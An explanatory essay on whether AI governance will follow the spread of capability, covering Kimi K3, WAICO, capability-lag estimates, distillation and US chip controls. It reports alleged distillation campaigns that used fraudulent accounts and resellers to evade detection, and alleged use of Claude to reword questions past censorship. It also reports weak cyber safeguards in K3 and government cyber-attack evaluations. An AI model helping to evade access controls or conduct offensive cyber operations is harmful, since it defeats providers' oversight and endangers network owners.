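# Whether international AI governance will follow the spread of the technology, and whether non-Western developers will set its norms

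## The question and the terms it depends on

International AI governance is the laws, treaties, technical standards and informal expectations that governments and companies use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence across borders. Two events of 16 July 2026 bear on who will set these rules. In Beijing, the start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants) that anyone could download by the end of the month. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Kimi K3* (2026), rated it about level with the American models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot, in its launch post on its product site, Kimi, ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of the other models the company tested. In Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence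 Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

*China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, treats China's AI models and its governance proposals as parts of one strategy. It argues that Beijing's proposals would get little hearing without models that people around the world want to use. The more general argument, which would apply to any country in China's position, is that AI capability will not stay in one country, so rules for it have to include every country able to build it, and those who supply the technology most widely will end up writing the rules. This argument combines forecasts with a recommendation, and it depends on terms ("open", "norm", "non-Western") that different writers use for different things.

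### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. To answer a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in layer after layer of calculation, and produces a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Engineers set the weights through training rather than choosing them directly. In training, the program predicts the next word throughout an enormous quantity of text, compares each prediction with the real word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The final weights contain almost everything the developer paid for in training, so anyone with a copy has the model's abilities without repeating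 the work.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers. Customers send requests and receive answers, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request, change the model quickly or switch it off. Governments can also have a closed model withdrawn, which nobody can do once other people have copied the weights. A Reuters story in Business Standard, *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*, reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns a month before K3 appeared.

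An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Modifying it usually means training it a little further on new examples, for instance to make it better at Swahili or tax law, or to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Moonshot's K3 was in practice a closed model for its first eleven days. People could use it through Moonshot's own services, but outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On 27 July, Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, after which it could not take them back.

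"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", but journalists and officials use it loosely. Programmers call software open-source when its developers publish the code others need to study and rebuild it, under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. The nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training code and either the training data or a description detailed enough for others to assemble a similar dataset. Developers of open-weight models usually withhold these. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists K3's weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure among what Moonshot released, but not the training data. Yet the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called K3 open-source on 18 July, nine days before outsiders could download even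 the weights. In news about Chinese models, it is safest to read "open-source" as "open-weight" unless the writer indicates otherwise.

Anyone can download K3, but only companies, universities and ministries with a data centre, and those who rent time from them, can run a model this large at full size. At one byte per number, its weights fill 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of almost ninety laptops with 32 gigabytes each.

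### Norms, standards and laws

One idea is that developers should test a new model, before release, for its ability to help someone break into computer networks. That idea can be adopted in several forms.

As a norm, the test is a shared expectation. Developers run it because their peers do and because customers and researchers would ask questions if they did not. A company that skips it is criticized and perhaps loses some business, but no official can punish it. As a technical standard, the test is written down by a committee in a standards body, which specifies how to run it and what to record, so an auditor can check a company against the text. Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or statute requires it. As a law, the test is compulsory within one territory, and a regulator there can fine a company that ignores it or keep its product off the market. Treaties are less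 direct, since they bind only the states that ratify them and generally reach a company through its own government.

Standards committees tend to write down what careful companies already do, and legislators short of technical knowledge borrow from those standards. But the difference between company practice, standards and law matters a great deal when someone claims that a supplier of AI models will "set the rules". A company in Hangzhou cannot pass a law for Brazil, though it might well influence what Brazilian developers regard as normal. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, similarly argues that the new organisation in Shanghai does not need official authority to shape how the world applies AI.

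Norms also differ from habits. If ten thousand companies build products on a model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, answering such requests becomes common. It becomes a norm only when developers and their customers consider it acceptable. Writers who infer norms from download counts often leave out this step, which is the one that needs evidence.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

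1. *Capability will spread beyond any one country.* People who believe this usually cite the capability lag, the time between one group of developers reaching a level of ability and another group matching it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found leading Chinese open-weight models performing at the level of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, against six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.) "Spread" covers two things, however. A ministry in Nairobi that downloads K3 can use a strong model; it has not acquired the means to train the next one.

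2. *Rules that bind only some developers fail.* Imagine that one country forbids its laboratories to release models above a certain level of hacking skill. A laboratory elsewhere releases one, so the danger arrives anyway, and the laboratories that obeyed have lost customers to the one that did not have to. How strong the premise is depends on the word "fail". A rule that delays a danger by six months has failed if the aim was to prevent it, and may have succeeded if the aim was to give hospitals and banks time to repair their software.

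3. *Governance must therefore include the others.* This is the recommendation. It leaves open who "the others" are (governments, or the companies themselves) and what including them involves, which could be anything from a seat at a conference to a binding promise with inspections.

4. *Whoever supplies the technology others build on shapes the norms.* Chatham House argues this about China, citing press reports of nearly one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models as a footprint that strengthens Beijing's bid to lead in drafting rules. Stanford HAI, in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, is more guarded: wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models "may" change which countries rely on whom and may affect governance and safety. The same brief has an instance of building on someone else's technology with the nationalities reversed. Many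 Chinese laboratories at first built their models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

5. *Those suppliers may not keep the safety practices of Western laboratories.* The practices in question include safety frameworks (published policies on which severe risks a developer tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what it then does), system cards (reports issued with a model on its abilities, its safety tests and their results), and safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. When British and American government testers tried K3, its safeguards did not block work on software exploits or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The premise is modest in form. "May not" asserts a possibility, and only evidence about particular developers can turn it into a prediction.

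The argument has two halves, and a person can accept either without the other. If capability spreads and rules that cover only some countries fail, there is a case for including more countries, whichever supplier becomes the most popular. If suppliers shape norms and the leading suppliers care less about safety, practice will gradually become less safe, whether or not governments meet. The first half supports including developers in writing the rules, but the second half gives reason to doubt those same developers' safety practices. The five premises don't establish whether joining would make the developers more careful or weaken the rules.

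The first half of the argument also has a gap. If rules that bind only some developers fail, the existing rules need to change, but governments could drop them instead of widening them. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took K3 as a sign that the United States cannot risk slowing AI development through excessive regulation, NDTV reported. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Kimi K3* that people routinely use Chinese releases this way, often to defeat AI regulation altogether. Sacks and the advocates of a global agreement draw opposite policy conclusions from much the same observation about the technology's spread. The "must" in the third premise is also only a claim about what would work, and states could fail to reach a wider agreement even if one is necessary.

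### Three meanings of "governance follows openness"

People sometimes summarize the argument with the slogan "governance follows openness", meaning that the rules will follow open models as they spread. The slogan has at least three readings. More states or developers may take part in making and keeping the rules. The rules themselves may become more permissive. Or authority may pass to the suppliers of open models, who then decide what counts as good practice.

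A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Ten countries have agreed to make their developers test every frontier model for hacking ability before release. A company in a country outside the agreement publishes the weights of a strong model.

- The ten invite the eleventh to join. It signs, accepts the test exactly as it stands, and leaves the original members in charge of the text. Membership has widened, with no loosening of the rule and no transfer of authority.
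- The ten invite nobody. They abolish the test so that their own companies can compete. The rules have become more permissive, while the same ten governments still write them.
- The ten keep their membership and keep a test just as demanding as before. But so many of their companies now build on the foreign model that they replace their own procedure with the one its developer publishes, and follow that developer's revisions from then on. Authority has moved, and nothing else has.

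Evidence for one reading is therefore not evidence for the others, although writers often use it that way. WAICO's growth is an example. By 9 November 2026 its founding members had grown from 29 to 38, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted by Yicai in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The count shows that one organisation's membership is widening, but not whether any member's rules have become stricter or looser, or whether Moonshot or Alibaba has gained more say over them. A growing organisation also need not bring the existing powers under common rules. The Business Times notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the original 29.

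### Who counts as non-Western

The most workable definition is geographical. Western developers are based in North America and Europe, and non-Western developers are based anywhere else. This grouping is a convenience. Non-Western developers have no common policy, common market or shared view of the United States or China.

Membership of two rival groupings shows the spread. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists nearly all the original WAICO signatories beside the 24 members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI and the security of its supply chains, launched in December 2025. India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica and were not among WAICO's 29 original signatories. The table gives the best-known model developers in each place.

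| Country | Main developers | Grouping, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Meituan, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (Zhipu) | WAICO |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, Naver | Pax Silica |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute, G42 | Pax Silica |
| India | Sarvam AI | Pax Silica |
| Japan | Preferred Networks, Sakana AI | Pax Silica |
| Singapore | AI Singapore (a national programme) | Pax Silica |

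Most Southeast Asian countries have signed the WAICO agreement, while the Philippines and Singapore are in Pax Silica. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, and Brunei and Viet Nam followed on 31 July, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Kazakhstan is in both WAICO and Pax Silica. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs told reporters that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with the American initiative, which suggests that some governments see no need to choose.

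The boundaries of "non-Western" are also unclear. Australia lies outside North America and Europe, but few people would call it non-Western. Russia lies partly in Europe but sides with China on this question, and its deputy prime minister hopes to use WAICO to promote Russian AI abroad. The usual alternative, "Global South", is no clearer. Chatham House applies it to all 29 original signatories, including Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

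Finally, whether a developer is Western does not determine whether its models are open. Meta released Llama's weights, and the American chipmaker Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. Baidu kept its models closed for years before it began releasing the weights of some of its flagship models. Chatham House writes that Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their weights at all. A Chinese developer under such a restriction would still be non-Western but would no longer supply the open models on which the argument depends.

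## How AI capability spreads between countries

AI capability spreads between countries by five main routes: published research, researchers who change employers, downloadable weights, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and falling training costs. Some of these let a country use a strong model without being able to train one. Training requires far more than use does, above all computing power, and Chinese developers have much less of it than their American rivals.

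### Research papers and researchers

Developers anywhere can read a research paper the day it appears and learn a method from it, such as training a model by trial and error. To turn that method into a working model, they still need engineers who can fill in what the paper leaves out, and computers to test which version works and then do a full training run.

AI capability can spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that measures AI progress, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other laboratories had their own within months, some using several times less computing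 power. In such cases, competitors catch up partly because they learn that the thing can be done, which persuades them to put effort into it.

Leading companies now publish less about their models. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Copying also takes time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a laboratory that understood a rival's method on release day would still need perhaps three months for its own training run. The rival would keep working during those months. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently cannot skip trial and error by reading about others' successes. American companies and DeepSeek can also read each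 other's papers with equal ease.

Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Pilz and colleagues thought that, as companies grew more secretive, unpublished methods spread mainly through staff who switched employers. In principle, a method can spread as quickly as someone can change jobs, provided the new employer has the computers to use it. But researchers also move towards the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Movement between jobs may well concentrate expertise in the United States as much as it spreads it to other countries.

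### Downloadable weights

Downloading a model's weights gives the recipient all the finished model's abilities at once, without the computation needed to train it. This training compute is measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, some eleven times as many. The gap with American models has been wider outside China. GPT-4 took nearly ninety times as much compute as Falcon-40B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released a few months later, in 2023. Anyone who downloads a Chinese or American model can do without that compute only until they want something better than the developer has chosen to release.

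Smaller models need less hardware, and they are improving too. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of Epoch AI's findings, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the abilities of frontier models within a year.

Model weights also spread from China to the United States. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the American coding-tool company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its agent Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for lower-level work. Thinking Machines, an American AI laboratory, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

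Download counts are a poor guide to how widely models are used. Chatham House cites nearly one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, but one company's servers can download the same files many times. Publishing a derivative (a modified version of a model) takes more commitment than downloading one, although a single enthusiast can publish dozens. Traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, leave out people who reach those models in other ways. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter are Chinese, but Epoch AI warns that most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through that service.

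### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include worked reasoning, the developer's model learns the steps as well as the conclusions. It gains only the skills that the questions drew out. The developer needs a reasonably good model to start from, access to the stronger one and some computing power, but not necessarily much data. About four billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a tiny fraction of a large model's training text, were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

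A student model's size limits how much it can learn. Epoch AI compares R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on its outputs. R1 solved 79.8% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%.

The essay's rough guess is that distillation can cut the computing power a laboratory needs several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. That is a large saving, but in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distilled models also tend to do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than on other tasks. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale training by trial and error, and a developer has to build its own infrastructure for that. The leaders can also withhold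 their best models. The essay argues that copying the leaders' ideas or distilling their models mainly helps a laboratory short of computing power catch up, and that such a laboratory has a real chance of overtaking them only if it invents better methods faster than they do.

### Falling training costs

Even without anyone's weights or outputs, training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of what follows. A developer with $i$ dollars can buy $f_h(i)$ operations, where $f_h$ stands for the price performance of hardware. Its algorithms turn those operations into a level of performance, $p$, so that

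$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $f_a$ stands for the efficiency of the algorithms. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same $i$ produces a higher $p$ each year. This has two effects. A fixed level of performance costs less, which lets more developers reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys more performance, and this holds for the biggest spenders too (the performance effect).

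In image recognition, better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by roughly 72% a year, or to about a thirteenth over two years. Language models may improve at a different rate, but the paper's one comparison is close to this. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

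Suppose a leading company spends $100 million and is the first to train a model that can find serious flaws in banking software. At the same rates, another company could do it for about $8 million two years later, and a university group for a little over $2 million a year after that. Three developers would then have the skill, but the leader would be as far ahead as before, because it would still be spending $100 million, now on a model that would have cost $4.5 billion at the start.

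Leading AI companies also increase their budgets over time. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, and companies widen their lead when they raise spending faster than everyone else and keep their best algorithms secret. The gap narrows when performance is so high that further improvement is of little use. For example, software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, the leaders gained almost nothing from extra spending, and others could catch up.

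On this model, the first premise holds for any fixed level of ability but is doubtful for the frontier. Some dangers depend on the fixed level, since a model that can break into a hospital's network remains dangerous even when better models exist elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use their better models to fix vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them, but doubt this would work everywhere, since attackers may have the advantage in fields such as biotechnology. The time available for such fixes is roughly the capability lag.

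### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the lag differ mostly because they compare different things. Those in the table come from Epoch AI; the UK institute AISI's original study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a programmer's analysis of Artificial Analysis scores.

| What is compared | When | Lag in months | Source |
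|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on a stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | From 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
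| Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This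 test is generous to open-weight models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, illustrates the stricter version. Its central score of 151.6 was higher than the 150.0 of GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was still below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months before K2.6, in November 2025.

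Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so a four-month lag equals about 5 points. When Epoch measured the gap directly, however, it found 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, with a plausible range of 7 to 11. Much of the difference comes from the generous test, which can count a model as having caught up while its central score is still lower. A six-month lag would equal 7 to 7.5 points at the same pace. These conversions only approximate the gap at any given time, because the best score rises in jumps when companies release new models.

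AISI tested only cyber skills and says its results don't support any conclusions about other abilities. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a technically trained beginner and some meant for specialists with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

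The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network of about twenty machines, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first eleven steps and overall got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for cyber work. AISI puts less weight on these results because it has few such networks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. One attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

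AISI's 2025 and 2026 figures suggest that the lag was shrinking. Epoch's October estimate for GLM-5.3 gives some reason to doubt that the trend has continued, though Epoch used its own cyber index, so its estimate is not strictly comparable with AISI's figures. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

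The average lag also leaves out factors that matter more than a month's difference in the estimate. Public benchmarks are easier to train for, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. The post adds that outside companies hosting the models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and leading laboratories restrict access to some of their best models. Anthropic, for instance, gives only a small number of companies access to Mythos 5.

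The lag also differs between countries. The open-weight models closest to the frontier on Epoch's index are Chinese, so the four-month lag describes a few Chinese companies and is almost no guide to what a laboratory in Seoul or Bengaluru could train itself.

A model half a year behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

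### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model yet when it was released, well ahead of DeepSeek V4 with 1.6 trillion. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its layers contain many small networks ("experts"), only a few of which process each token. Moonshot's model card lists 896 experts, of which 16 process any one token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. The model accepts text, images and video and can take in a million tokens at once.

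Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 on its own service, Gordon reports, which was less than a third of the $50 that Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5 but far more than the price of GLM-5.2 ($4.40) or DeepSeek V4 ($0.87). Demand was still high enough that within days Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to suspend new registrations, according to the Russian outlet The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3 в краже технологий Anthropic* (2026). A company can evidently come close to the frontier in quality and still lack the computing capacity to meet demand.

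In one of the first independent rankings, by the company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), Axios reported. Arena has people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. In its general text ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks earlier. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, placed K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, in line with Moonshot's own ranking. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027.

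On those results, K3 appears to be weeks behind. But Axios cautioned that the model had been out for only hours and that early scores might overstate how reliably it did real work. The Decoder reported that in British and American government tests, K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Because K3's lag seems to differ between front-end coding and hacking, a single average would not accurately describe either.

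### The dispute over distillation

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, offered another explanation for K3's quality. He wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch quickly between ways of reaching American models and so avoid detection. He also alleged that the company had bought servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, which is a separate issue of chip controls. Kratsios accepted distillation as a way to make smaller, more efficient models but objected to its covert use on an industrial scale, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*.

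In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.

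The companies allegedly used different methods. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers and reword politically sensitive questions to get past censorship. Moonshot targeted Claude's coding, data analysis and use of software tools. MiniMax was still using Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

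Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were as long, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over one billion, less than the four billion that were enough to distil R1. So even if Anthropic's counts are accurate, they are much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's models than about MiniMax's.

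Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests (some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff) and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It described this evidence but did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the three laboratories and argued for export controls in the same post, though neither fact makes the accusation false. The Insider reports that in April OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share data on attempts to copy their models. This suggests that Anthropic's domestic competitors also took the problem seriously. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and Z.ai as well.

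Beijing had already called such complaints from American companies groundless, according to The Insider. Moonshot, Anthropic and the Chinese embassy had not commented on the July accusation when ASCII.jp published *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, also attributes the claim to the Trump administration.

Soon after K3's launch, a screenshot circulated of the model introducing itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found in a statistical analysis that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Training on Claude's outputs would produce this behaviour, but training on web pages where people have posted conversations with Claude would also produce it to some extent. The name "Claude" is also not evidence of which Claude model the text came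 from, or of whether Moonshot obtained it by fraud.

Sceptics also argued that Moonshot had too little time to train K3 on Fable's answers. ASCII.jp dates Fable's release to 1 July, fifteen days before K3's launch. But Fable must have appeared earlier, because yaroslavvb's data from 17 June already include a score for it. Fifteen days may also be less of an obstacle if MiniMax really did change targets within a day. A pseudonymous commentator whom NDTV quotes claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. Even if that is true, Moonshot could still have trained K3 further on Fable's answers later.

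Distillation works and is common, and K3's training data very probably included text written by some version of Claude. But nobody outside the companies and the American government can tell from what has been published whether Moonshot distilled Fable in particular, or how much any such distillation contributed to K3's ability.

If followers owe most of their progress to the leaders' outputs, they are in effect relying on the leaders' research spending, and the four-month lag measures how fast they can copy, not how fast they could develop the same abilities alone. Anthropic draws this conclusion and argues that people wrongly take the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress as proof that export controls have failed. If this is right, the leading companies could slow everyone behind them by no longer selling access to their best models. Capability would still spread beyond one country, but only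 while a few firms in that country kept selling access.

The extent of followers' reliance on leaders' models is uncertain and should not be overstated. A several-fold saving in computing power is large, but it still leaves a good deal that followers must have done themselves. K3's win in front-end coding is hard to explain by copying alone. It is also difficult to keep followers from using leaders' models. Anthropic was already refusing to sell to Chinese companies when, by its own account, three of them obtained 16 million exchanges with Claude. A developer that withholds a model from everyone gives up the income from it. Even a complete cut-off would not recall weights that people have already downloaded, or stop training from getting cheaper. In Pilz and colleagues' model, followers without distillation would still reach any given level of ability, but later.

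## What governments can still keep from spreading

Governments can do little about published research or falling training costs. They have more control over three things that followers want: the chips used to train models, access to the leaders' closed models, and unpublished model weights. In 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls and, for eighteen days, barred foreigners from using two American models. China, whose companies had released the strongest open weights, proposed requiring licenses to export such weights.

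### Chips, and computers for rent

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending something abroad, and officials can refuse. The United States announced controls on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022 and expanded them a year later, partly to stop companies getting round them (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). By the autumn of 2026, sellers needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to supply them anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

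These controls covered shipping the chips but not using them remotely. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them in someone else's data centre. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had built around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

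On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a rule restricting the remote rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. It took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Twelve million units equal about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch report cited in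 The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

That limit is low for training a large model. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million units come to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If a company gets 40% of that speed in practice, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the size of the largest Chinese runs, would take a little over two years. A company under the limit can run experiments, adapt existing models and serve customers, but it can't train a competitive new model in reasonable time.

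The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre in Johor starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, its owner needs American authorisation, and owners already over the limit have 90 days to get it. Suppliers have to find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. If the centre won't tell them, the rule presumes they know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also applies to go-betweens that train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

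Export controls also affect developers outside China. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and reports every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Singapore and the Emirates face the requirement even though they belong to the American-led Pax Silica.

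There is better evidence of renting, which was largely legal, than of smuggling. The White House's claim that Moonshot used restricted chips in Thailand remains an allegation. The Vanguard USA reports that American officials want to blacklist Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer caught up in a spying scandal. Neither that report nor BIS's judgement that the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" shows how many chips reached China. Malaysia may provide better records, because its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

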